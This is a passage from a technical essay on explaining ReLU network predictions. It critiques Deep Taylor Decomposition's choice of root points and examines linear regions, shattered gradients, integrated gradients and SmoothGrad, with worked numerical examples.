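Each of the four maps sums to 7, and every root lies on the edge of the region around $x$. All four are consistent with Taylor's theorem, although one map gives $x_1$ six times as much relevance as $x_2$ and another gives them equal relevance.

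Montavon and colleagues originally advised choosing a rule by the kind of input. They recommend the z+ rule for layers that receive ReLU activations, because its roots are then never negative, the w² rule for unrestricted real numbers, and a third rule for pixels, whose values have upper and lower limits. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a short companion paper, states the conditions for the z+ rule as positive inputs and a negative bias. These conditions narrow the choice but don't fully determine it. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, a method of dividing credit from game theory, which four axioms determine uniquely. The Deep Taylor Decomposition has no comparable set of axioms.

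A better argument for the z+ rule is continuity. Montavon and colleagues illustrate it with the larger of two positive numbers, which a small ReLU network can compute as

$$\max(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1) + \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2).$$

At $(1.1, 1)$ gradient × input gives $(1.1, 0)$, and at $(1, 1.1)$ it gives $(0, 1.1)$, so a small change in the input moves the whole explanation from one feature to the other. The z+ rule gives $(0.6, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.6)$ at the same two points. Montavon and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they moved a handwritten digit across the input of a trained network. The gradient-based scores changed abruptly, while those of the Deep Taylor Decomposition changed fairly smoothly.

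This is a real advantage, but the z+ map can also give credit to inputs that have no local effect. At $(1.1, 1)$, a small change in $x_2$ does not affect the output, yet the map gives $x_2$ nearly half the credit. This can be defended because $x_2$ would start to affect the output if $x_1$ fell by more than 0.1. But that defence relies on the function's behaviour outside the linear region, which a first-order expansion inside the region can't describe.

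### The assumption that makes the rules cheap

Applying the recursion exactly would require searching for a root of each relevance function in each layer. The rules avoid this search by assuming the training-free relevance model, which treats the relevance of unit $j$ as its activation times a positive constant, $R_j = a_j c_j$. The relevance then has the form of a ReLU unit with rescaled weights, so the search directions in the table apply to every layer.

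Montavon and colleagues argue that $c_j$ is approximately constant, because it depends on $a_j$ only through two nested sums, which dilute the effect. Sixt and Landgraf reply that no constant can hold for all inputs, and that $c_j$ can be locally constant only if the roots stay in the linear region.

A stronger objection is that the coefficients $c_j$ cannot be constant where the z+ map differs from gradient × input. Under the z+ rule the relevances in a layer always add up to the logit, so $f = \sum_j a_j c_j$. If the coefficients stayed exactly constant while the activations varied a little, differentiating this sum would give $c_j = \partial f/\partial a_j$, and the z+ map would be gradient × input.

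At $x = (2,1)$ the z+ map $(5,2)$ corresponds to coefficients of 2.5 and 2, whereas the gradient is $(3,1)$. The first coefficient works out to $3 - x_2/x_1$, so it falls from 2.5 to 2.25 when $x_2$ rises to 1.5, although no gate flips. Dilution does not help as much as it seems to. The full derivative is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_m} = c_m + \sum_j a_j \frac{\partial c_j}{\partial a_m},$$

and the sum on the right has one term for each unit in the layer. A wider layer makes each term smaller but also adds more of them. The terms that the model drops as negligible add up to the entire difference between the z+ map and gradient × input.

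The roots can also end up in the wrong linear region. Suppose we add a third layer to the example, with a single ReLU unit that receives $-1$ times the first hidden activation and 5 times the second. At $x$ its output is $-3 + 5 = 2$. Only the second hidden unit contributes positively, so it receives all the relevance, and its z+ root is $(1,1)$, as before. At $(1,1)$ the hidden activations are 2 and 0, so the new unit has a pre-activation of $-2$ and is off. It switches off on the way from $x$ to the root, before the second hidden unit does. The network's gradient is therefore $(4,-6)$ at $x$ but zero at the root.

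### What recursion cannot do

Sixt and Landgraf prove four propositions about the exact recursion, without the training-free assumption. The first is that the region in which a relevance function is linear lies inside the corresponding region of the network. They conclude that working layer by layer does not provide a larger region from which to choose the roots.

The proof is a short induction that starts at the output. The idea is easiest to see when the roots are locally constant, meaning they don't move when the input moves slightly. The relevance of unit $k$ is then $g_k(a_k - r_k)$, where $g_k$ is the derivative of the logit with respect to $a_k$ and $r_k$ is a fixed number, so the slope of the relevance is $g_k$. Wherever the network's gradient changes, the slope of some relevance also changes, so each boundary of the network is also a boundary of the relevance functions. A root that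 must stay close to the input must therefore stay just as close after any number of recursive steps.

The proposition also covers roots that move with the input, and it can fail for them. For example, the slope of $f(a) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$ changes from 1 to 2 at $a = 1$. Suppose the root is halfway from $a$ to 1 when $a < 1$, and a quarter of the way from $a$ to 1 when $a > 1$. Each root is then in the same region as its input, but the relevance is $(a-1)/2$ on both sides, so it is linear across the boundary. Roots have to be designed to produce this result, but the printed induction does not exclude them.

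### Constant roots lead back to the gradient

According to the second proposition, if all root points are locally constant, the whole recursion collapses to

$$R(x) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde x).$$

The proof differentiates the relevances layer by layer. Subtracting a constant root doesn't affect a derivative, so each step down multiplies by the Jacobian of one layer, as in backpropagation. The hidden-layer roots drop out, leaving only the input-layer root. With $\tilde x = (1,0)$, the formula gives $(3,1)$ for the first logit, the same map as the single expansion. With $\tilde x$ at the origin, it gives gradient × input, as LRP-0 does.

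The formula requires all units in the first hidden layer to share one input root, but the recursion does not. If the first unit has the constant root $(0,0)$ and the second has $(1,1)$, the map at $x$ is $(5,2)$. The layers above the first still affect the map only through their true derivatives, so the explanation cannot become insensitive to them.

Sixt and Landgraf point out that using one constant root for each linear region would save computation, since the search would have to find it only once. But the root could then jump at every boundary between regions, and the explanation would be no more stable than the gradient, which the method was supposed to improve on.

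### Moving roots allow almost anything

For their third proposition, Sixt and Landgraf let the root depend on the layer's input. The derivative of a relevance then has an extra term. For a single unit above,

$$\nabla R_k = g_k\,\bigl(e_k - \nabla r_k(a)\bigr),$$

where $e_k$ is the vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The theory restricts where the root lies but not how fast it moves, so $\nabla r_k$ is free. Each further step down uses this derivative, and the free term passes into the explanation. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation.

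The example network shows how far this goes. Place the hidden-layer root for the first logit at $(s, -2s)$ with $s = (3h_2 - h_1)/2$. The logit $2h_1 + h_2$ is zero at every such point. At $x$, where the hidden activations are 3 and 1, $s$ is zero, so the root is the origin and the hidden units receive 6 and 1 as before. As functions of the input, however, their relevances are now

$$2(h_1 - s) = 6x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_2 + 2s = 3x_1 - 5x_2 .$$

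The first is zero at $(2,0)$ and the second at $(2,1.2)$, and both points lie inside the region around $x$. Expanding from them gives $(0,6)$ and $(0,1)$. The final map is $(0,7)$, which attributes the whole logit to $x_2$, whereas gradient × input attributes one seventh of it to $x_2$. The total is right, and every root is a zero in the correct region.

When $s$ is nonzero, this hidden root has a negative coordinate, which ReLU activations never have. The method recommends roots within the layer's range but does not require them. Requiring them would rule out this construction, because both output weights are positive and the origin is therefore the only non-negative zero. With weights of both signs, as in any real network, many non-negative zeros would remain.

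Every explanation by comparison leaves some freedom in choosing what to compare against. Asking why the logit is 7 and not 3 is a different question from asking why it is 7 and not 2. A user who chooses a root in the input space can at least look at it and decide whether the comparison makes sense. In the recursion, however, the choice is contained in the slopes of root functions in hidden layers, which hardly anyone would think to inspect.

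### Smooth activations are no way out

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, would avoid small linear regions, but the fourth proposition shows that it introduces higher-order derivatives. By the product rule, differentiating a relevance also differentiates the derivative inside it. The resulting second derivative is zero in a ReLU network but not in a smooth one. Each further layer of a smooth network raises the order by one, so a network of $n$ layers leads to derivatives of order $n$. Sixt and Landgraf remark that nobody knows how such chains of derivatives behave.

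The extra term appears only if the root varies, because a derivative taken at a fixed point is constant. Constant roots therefore avoid the higher derivatives but introduce an ordinary approximation error in every layer.

Sixt and Landgraf also suggest that a smooth activation would allow any root, given enough terms of the Taylor series. This does not hold for softplus, whose series around $z = 0$ converges only for $|z| < \pi$ because the function has a singularity at $z = i\pi$. If a unit's pre-activation is 0 at the root and 5 at the input, adding more terms makes the approximation worse.

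### What the choice of root does to the rank

Suppose that all classes share one constant root $\tilde x$. Their maps are then the rows of

$$J\,\operatorname{diag}(x - \tilde x),$$

the true Jacobian with each column rescaled. The rank of this matrix is at most the rank of $J$, and it equals the rank of $J$ if the root differs from the input in every feature. Parallel class maps then have the same cause as parallel class gradients and are just as correct.

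Giving each class its own root removes this guarantee. At $x' = (1,2)$, where $J$ has rank one, the root $(-2,2)$ for the first logit gives the map $(6,0)$, and the root $(0,0)$ for the second gives $(1,2)$. Each root is a zero of its logit on the edge of the correct region. Both logits depend only on $x_1 + x_2$, but a reader would think from these maps that the two classes rely on different features.

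The z+ rule departs from the Jacobian differently, as the three-layer example shows. The z+ root for the output unit is $(h_1, h_1/5)$ in the hidden layer, so it moves with $h_1$. The exact expansion gives the second hidden unit the relevance $5h_2 - h_1$. The training-free model replaces this with $2h_2$, which also equals 2 at $x$ but drops the negative dependence on $h_1$. Making this replacement in every layer substitutes a product of non-negative matrices for the Jacobian, and Sixt and colleagues showed that such products converge to rank one. The product arises only when the moving root is combined with the assumption of constant coefficients, which discards the contribution of the root's movement.

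The Deep Taylor Decomposition is equivalent to gradient × input when the roots are locally constant, while the convergence occurs under the z+ rule, and no single map has both problems. Summaries of this work sometimes merge the two cases. ORCHID's *DTD critique* (2024), an online digest of Sixt and Landgraf's paper, presents the equivalence without the condition that the roots are locally constant. If the equivalence held without that condition, the method would use the network's own Jacobian and could not by itself become insensitive to the later layers.

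### Testing where the roots lie

Sixt and Landgraf also tested whether the rules' roots stay in the input's linear region. They used a network with ten inputs, three layers of ten ReLU units, and random weights and biases of zero or below. For 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, they computed the roots explicitly and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. If the theory's conditions held, the gradients would always be equal. For the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, they were equal for 38.70% of the roots. The share was also below 100% for LRP-0, the w² rule and the z+ rule.

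Two points in the same region must have equal gradients, but points in different regions can too, so the true share could be even lower. They also found that 13.85% of the gamma rule's roots had exactly the same network output as the input. Such a root can't explain any of the output, because there is no difference to distribute.

The percentages need some caution because the paper's printed algorithm and its theory can place the root at different points. To get from the input to the root, the algorithm takes a step equal to the unit's relevance divided by $w_j \cdot v$, while the theory uses the unit's pre-activation divided by $w_j \cdot v$, so the steps are equal only if the relevance equals the pre-activation. In the example network, the first hidden unit has a pre-activation of 3 and a relevance of 6. The printed algorithm would put its gamma root at $(-2,-1)$, where both hidden units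 are off, while the theory puts it at the origin, on the edge of the correct region. Sixt and Landgraf compared their implementation with Captum, a widely used software library, and found differences below $10^{-8}$. That comparison doesn't test where the root is placed, because it concerns the attributions, which are the same wherever the algorithm places the root.

The figure of 38.70% may therefore be too low or too high for the roots that the theory prescribes. It supports Sixt and Landgraf's claim that roots can leave the region, but the claim does not depend on it. One network is enough to show this, and in the three-layer example the z+ root leaves the region with the step length that the theory prescribes. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse in deeper networks, because these have more and smaller regions.

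### Attempts at repair

Doubts about the theory predate the four propositions. Gu, Yang and Tresp examined the Deep Taylor Decomposition as the foundation of layer-wise relevance propagation, concluded that the resulting maps do not discriminate between classes, and proposed a contrastive version. Montavon and colleagues themselves advised using few fully connected layers, since relevance otherwise spreads over too many units. Both suggestions aim to improve the heatmaps, but neither settles which root points the theory should allow. The 2023 defence by Binder and colleagues does not address the root points either.

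*Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) acknowledges that the roots can lie outside the range of local linearity and that the decomposition then fails. The paper proposes learning the roots by gradient descent and constraining the final selection, and it reports significantly better explanations for a range of classifiers. Such constraints could keep the roots where a first-order expansion is valid, but that would not be enough to answer the third proposition, because the map $(0,7)$ came from roots that all met this condition already. Better benchmark scores can show that a choice of roots is useful, but not that it is the only choice Taylor's theorem allows.

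Sixt and Landgraf see no way to save the theory. They recommend methods with a simpler justification, such as finding how much of the input one can delete without changing the output, or how the input would have to change for the network to predict another class.

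## Explaining a change that leaves the linear region

Deleting part of an image, or changing the image until the network predicts another class, usually moves the input out of its linear region. The Jacobian at the original image then no longer predicts the output exactly. The size of the error depends on where the region's boundaries lie and how much the Jacobian changes at each one.

### The distance to the nearest boundary

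Inside a region, every hidden unit's pre-activation $z$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so moving the input by $\delta$ changes $z$ to $z + \nabla z \cdot \delta$. The shortest move that brings $z$ to zero runs along its gradient and has length $|z|/\lVert\nabla z\rVert$. The smallest of these lengths over all hidden units,

$$r(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\lVert \nabla z_j(x) \rVert},$$

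is the radius of the largest ball around $x$ in which no gate changes.

The linear formula for a unit in a deep layer holds only until an earlier gate flips. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes the inputs at which such a unit switches as a "bent hyperplane", which is flat within each region of the earlier layers and can bend only at the boundaries between them. The bends do not affect the minimum distance $r$, because along any straight line from $x$, all the linear formulas hold until the first gate flips. No pre-activation can therefore reach zero at a distance of less than $r$, and one reaches zero at distance $r$ in the direction of the nearest hyperplane.

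Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) prove this result in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*. They add that the ball's radius may be smaller than the distance to the nearest change in the Jacobian, because a gate can flip without affecting the output. The formula needs the gradient of every hidden unit, which they compute by freezing the gates and running the resulting linear network once for each input feature and once on an all-zero input. In their test, a training step was about 12 times faster with this method than with backpropagation.

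In the example network at $x = (2,1)$, the pre-activations are 3 and 1, and both gradients have length 1.41. The two boundaries are therefore 2.12 and 0.71 away, and $r = 0.71$. The third-layer unit added in the discussion of root points has a pre-activation of 2 and a gradient of $(4,-6)$, so its boundary is only 0.28 away.

The radius is a worst case over all directions. From $x$, the input can move towards $(3,0)$ or $(4,2)$ indefinitely without flipping a gate. Comparing the gates before and after a particular change is enough to check it. Inputs that share an activation pattern form a convex set, so if all the gates agree, the line segment between the two inputs lies in one region and the linear prediction is exact.

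### What happens at a crossing

Moving from $x$ to $x' = (1,2)$ covers a distance of 1.41, twice the radius, and crosses the boundary at $(1.5, 1.5)$. The Jacobian at $x$ predicts logits of $(5,1)$ at $x'$, but the true logits are $(6,3)$. The prediction uses an activation of $-1$ for the second hidden unit, as if the unit were still on, but its actual activation is 0. Multiplying this difference of 1 by the unit's outgoing weights of 1 and 2 gives the error of $(1,2)$.

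The same reasoning works for any boundary. The network's output is continuous, so the Jacobians on the two sides must agree about movements along the boundary. They can differ only for movement across it, which means that their difference is a matrix of rank one. If a straight path crosses several boundaries one at a time, the errors add up:

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) - J(x)\,\delta = \sum_b (J_b - J_{b-1})\,\delta_b .$$

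Here $J_0$ is the Jacobian at $x$, $J_b$ is the Jacobian after boundary $b$, and $\delta_b$ is the part of the move that remains at that boundary. The example has one boundary, halfway through the move, and the formula gives $(1,2)$.

A linear explanation loses little accuracy across a nearby boundary if the Jacobian barely changes there. Suppose the example network had leaky ReLUs that multiply negative pre-activations by 0.9. The boundaries would be in the same places and the radius would still be 0.71, but the logits at $x'$ would be $(5.1, 1.2)$, close to the predicted $(5,1)$.

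### How many regions there are

In the worst case, each new layer splits every existing region, so the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe a sawtooth function with $2^n$ teeth that a network can compute with only $3n + 4$ units. When they added a little noise to the weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared.

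"Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks" proves that in a randomly initialized network, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of hidden units. A unit's pre-activation seldom crosses zero many times along the segment, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of boundaries. In networks trained on MNIST, lines through the origin and a training image crossed about as many regions as there were hidden units. The count changed by only a small factor during training.

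A line can cross few linear regions even when the input space contains very many. For $N$ hidden units and $d$ inputs, the bound in the paper on activation patterns is $N^d/d!$ regions on average, up to a constant multiplying $N$, regardless of depth. In a two-dimensional slice of the input space this is $N^2/2$, close to what Hanin and Rolnick counted. But for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and 10,000 hidden units, the same expression exceeds $10^{1200}$. If there are fewer hidden units than inputs, the bound is $2^N$, the number of all conceivable activation patterns.

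The regions are also small. Hanin and Rolnick found average distances to the nearest boundary between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ throughout training, where $N$ is the number of neurons. For a network with three hidden layers of 64 units ($N = 192$), that is 0.002 to 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by a single grey level out of 256 moves the image by 0.004.

A rough calculation explains the size. In a random network without biases, $z = \nabla z \cdot x$, so $|z|/\lVert\nabla z\rVert$ is the length of the component of $x$ along a roughly random direction. This length is typically close to the root-mean-square pixel value, but varies across units like the absolute value of a Gaussian variable. If the units were independent, the smallest of $N$ such lengths would average about $1.25/N$ times the root-mean-square pixel value. For MNIST, this gives $0.42/N$, near the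 lower end of the measured range. The estimate doesn't depend on the depth or the number of pixels, so a deep network has small regions mainly because it has many units.

### Whether training enlarges the regions

Lee and colleagues trained networks to have larger linear regions. They penalized hidden units for steep gradients and for pre-activations within 1 of zero, the two quantities in the formula for the radius. On MNIST, the median radius rose from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with accuracy unchanged at 98%, and to 0.0297 when they let accuracy fall to 97%.

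After ordinary training, each of the 10,000 test images was in its own region. In the network with 97% accuracy, the images occupied 8,523 regions, and some regions contained similar-looking digits of different classes, such as a 1 and a 7. Images in the same region share a Jacobian, so their gradient maps for any given class are identical.

The gain was much smaller for an 18-layer residual network trained on photographs. Finding the radius for this network required too much computation, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the gradient of the correct class changed within a small neighbourhood of each image. The penalty reduced the median change by only about 6%.

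Ordinary training can also reduce the density of boundaries near the data if it continues long enough. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* defines local complexity as the average density of boundaries around the data when small random shifts are added to the biases. A unit contributes most to this density where its gradient is large and its pre-activation is near zero. In networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images, with initial weights twice the usual size, the density dropped late in training. Humayun and colleagues had reported a similar drop in 2024. Hanin and Rolnick saw only small changes, but they trained for just 20 epochs.

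The paper also connects the boundaries to rank by proving an upper bound on local complexity that falls when the hidden layers' Jacobians lose rank, provided that the gradients stay bounded. Low rank may therefore make a local explanation valid over a larger area. In one synthetic task, the rank and the density of boundaries fell together late in training. The relationship was more complicated on other datasets, as one might expect when the theory gives only an upper bound.

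### Shattered gradients

In 2017 Balduzzi and colleagues described a problem they called shattered gradients. As a plain network gets deeper, its gradients at different inputs become less correlated, until they resemble white noise.

In a simple model, two inputs each switch on half the units in every layer, independently of each other, so a quarter of the units are on for both. Backpropagation uses the same weights for both inputs, but the two gradients share only the paths through units that are on for both. Each layer therefore halves the correlation between the gradients, which falls to about 0.001 after ten layers. More generally, each layer of a random network multiplies the correlation by $1 - \theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs' activations in that layer. At 3.6° this factor is 0.98, and if the angle stayed the same in every layer, the correlation would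 fall to 0.36 after 50 layers. Balduzzi and colleagues found that skip connections make the decay much slower.

The output can be almost smooth even when the gradient is shattered. For example, suppose a zigzag with slopes of $+5$ and $-5$ and a height of at most 0.01 is added to a straight line with slope 1. The result stays within 0.01 of the line, but its slope alternates between 6 and $-4$. Using either slope to predict the output one unit away gives an error of about 5.

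### Many boundaries but little curvature

In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) tested whether the number of regions is a good measure of how nonlinear a trained network is. They shifted each of 1,024 training images around a circle with a radius of four pixels and joined eight of the shifted copies with straight lines. They found nearly all the regions along each line by repeatedly calculating where the next gate would flip and moving just past that point. They then measured how far the outputs departed from a straight line between the values at the two ends.

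The number of regions predicted this deviation poorly, with a rank correlation across paths between $-0.15$ and 0.27. When some or all of the training labels were random, so that a VGG network had to learn a more irregular function, the deviation rose and the number of regions fell on practically every path. In a residual network, widening the layers beyond the point where the network could fit all its training labels reduced the deviation but kept increasing the number of regions. Gamba and colleagues conclude that neighbouring regions in large networks can have very similar linear functions.

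Their measure compares outputs, not slopes, so it would also be small for the zigzag. A low deviation is therefore reassuring when explaining the difference between two inputs, but it does not guarantee that the gradient at either input is representative. Lee and colleagues' measurements on photographs address the gradient more directly.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, compare the input $x$ with a baseline $\tilde x$, often a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies each average derivative by the change in its feature:

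$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\tilde x + t(x - \tilde x)\bigr)\,dt .$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(\tilde x)$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus, however many regions the path crosses. In a ReLU network, the integral is the average of these regions' Jacobians, weighted by each region's share of the path. Software usually approximates this average by sampling points on the path, and comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output checks the approximation.

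For the change from $x$ to $x'$, half the path lies in each region.

| Jacobian used | Scores, first logit | Sum | Scores, second logit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At $x$ | $(-3, 1)$ | $-2$ | $(-3, -1)$ | $-4$ |
| At $x'$ | $(-2, 2)$ | 0 | $(-1, 1)$ | 0 |
| Average along the path | $(-2.5, 1.5)$ | $-1$ | $(-2, 0)$ | $-2$ |

The logits change by $-1$ and $-2$, so only the average gives the right totals. Averaging also works for the root point $(0,1)$, where neither gradient gave the right total for the first logit. The scores are $(5, 0)$, which sum to the true difference.

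With a black baseline and no biases, the whole path lies in one region, and the method reduces to gradient × input.

### Averaging gradients over noise

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. With unlimited samples, this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed network, whose output at $x$ is the mean output over noisy copies of $x$. For noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature,

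$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\bigr] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x+\varepsilon)\bigr] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\bigr].$$

The method works on shattered gradients because the last expression contains outputs but no gradients. However steep a zigzag of height $a$ is, it can add at most about $0.8\,a/\sigma$ to any averaged derivative. With a height of 0.01 and $\sigma = 0.1$, this limit is 0.08, compared with 5 in the ordinary gradient.

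The average depends on how often the noise moves the input into each region. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2025) shows how to calculate the probability of each activation pattern when the inputs follow a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians. A pattern's probability is the probability that the pre-activations, computed with that pattern's gates, have signs that match the pattern.

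In the example network at $x$ with $\sigma = 1$, the first hidden unit is on with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.76. The two are independent, so both stay on in 75% of noisy copies, even though 78% of the noise vectors are longer than the radius of 0.71. SmoothGrad's averaged gradients are $(2.73, 1.21)$ and $(2.50, -0.54)$, compared with $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ at $x$.

Some of the noise in a gradient map has sources other than region boundaries. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images in which they had replaced the upper left corner with random pixels. The gradients in that corner were not zero, although its pixels carried no information about the class. Kim and colleagues argue that networks pass on irrelevant features instead of filtering them out, and they call the resulting maps untruthful. That seems too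 harsh, because a non-zero gradient correctly shows that the logit responds to a pixel, even if the response doesn't help with the task. If the response is consistent across noisy copies of the image, averaging the gradients will preserve it.

### The rank of an average

At $x' = (1,2)$ only the first hidden unit is on, and at $(-1,-2)$ only the second. The Jacobian has rank one at both points, but the average of the two Jacobians does not:

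$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 1.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Integrated gradients use this average for the input $x'$ and the baseline $(-1,-2)$. The straight line between these points passes through the origin and lies half in each region. The resulting scores are $(3,2)$ for the first logit and $(3,-2)$ for the second, whereas gradient × input at $x'$ gives $(2,4)$ and $(1,2)$, which are parallel.

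Both pairs of maps are correct. The parallel maps come from the response to small changes at $x'$, while the integrated maps divide up the difference between the logits at the baseline, $(1,2)$, and those at $x'$, $(6,3)$. Someone who mistook an integrated map for a local one would conclude from the score of $-2$ that raising $x_2$ lowers the second logit, when at $x'$ raising $x_2$ increases it.

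Averaging can also reduce the rank. The function $f(x_1,x_2) = (x_1, |x_2|)$ has a Jacobian of rank two wherever the derivative exists. At a point with $x_2 = 0$, noise makes $x_2$ positive as often as negative, so the derivatives of the second output cancel and SmoothGrad's average has rank one.

Each boundary changes the Jacobian by a matrix of rank one, so the average Jacobian along a path with $k$ crossings has a rank at most $k$ higher than the Jacobian at the input. Whether the rank rises depends on how the regions differ. If a network responds to the same single direction in every region, all the averages have rank one and the class maps stay parallel. In the clipping example, the Jacobian has rank one throughout the square ring, but an average over the areas to the right of the hole and above it has rank two.

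### Objections to the baseline

Integrated gradients always gives a score of zero to a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero, even if the network recognizes an animal by its black fur. In the example network, $x_2$ gets a score of zero for the first logit with the baseline $(0,1)$, but a score of 1 with the origin as the baseline.

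In the method's defense, a user can at least inspect the baseline, unlike a root point in a hidden layer. One remedy is to average the scores over many baselines, such as a sample of training images. A black pixel then gets a score from comparisons with images in which that pixel is lighter, but the average is harder to interpret because it combines many comparisons.

The choice of path also matters. For the move from $x$ to $x'$, changing $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives scores of $(-3,2)$ for the first logit, while the opposite order gives $(-2,1)$. The straight line gives $(-2.5,1.5)$, halfway between them. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line on grounds of symmetry, since it does not favour any feature by changing it first. Sixt and Landgraf mention that Lundstrom and colleagues later found flaws in the theoretical case for the method. Symmetry is still a sensible reason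 to prefer the straight line, though it does not rule out other methods.

### Paths through unrealistic inputs

Points halfway between a black image and a photograph are darkened photographs, and points between two photographs are double exposures. The network may have seen nothing like them in training, so its behaviour there may be arbitrary. The following function, which a ReLU network can compute, shows how much this can matter:

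$$b(x) = 100\,\max\bigl(0,\ \min(x_1 - 0.4,\ 0.6 - x_2,\ 0.7 - x_1,\ x_2 - 0.3)\bigr).$$

Suppose we add to a logit a function that is zero outside a small square in the middle of the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. On that path, the function rises from 0 to 10 because $x_1$ increases, then falls back to 0 because $x_2$ increases. Adding it therefore changes the integrated gradients by $+10$ for $x_1$ and $-10$ for $x_2$. If no realistic input falls inside the square, the network's predictions in practice stay the same. Checking the sum of the scores does not reveal the problem, because the two changes cancel.

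One can reply that the bump is part of the function the network computes, so a method that explains this function should account for it. This defence works for a developer who wants to find such bumps, but not for a user who wants to know how the network treats real images. A baseline close to the input is safer for that user because a shorter path is less likely to pass through unrealistic inputs, although it explains a smaller difference.

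SmoothGrad involves a similar compromise. Weak noise keeps the samples close to the original image, but the possible contribution of a zigzag, $0.8\,a/\sigma$, grows as $\sigma$ shrinks. Stronger noise suppresses the zigzag better but makes the samples less like the network's training data.
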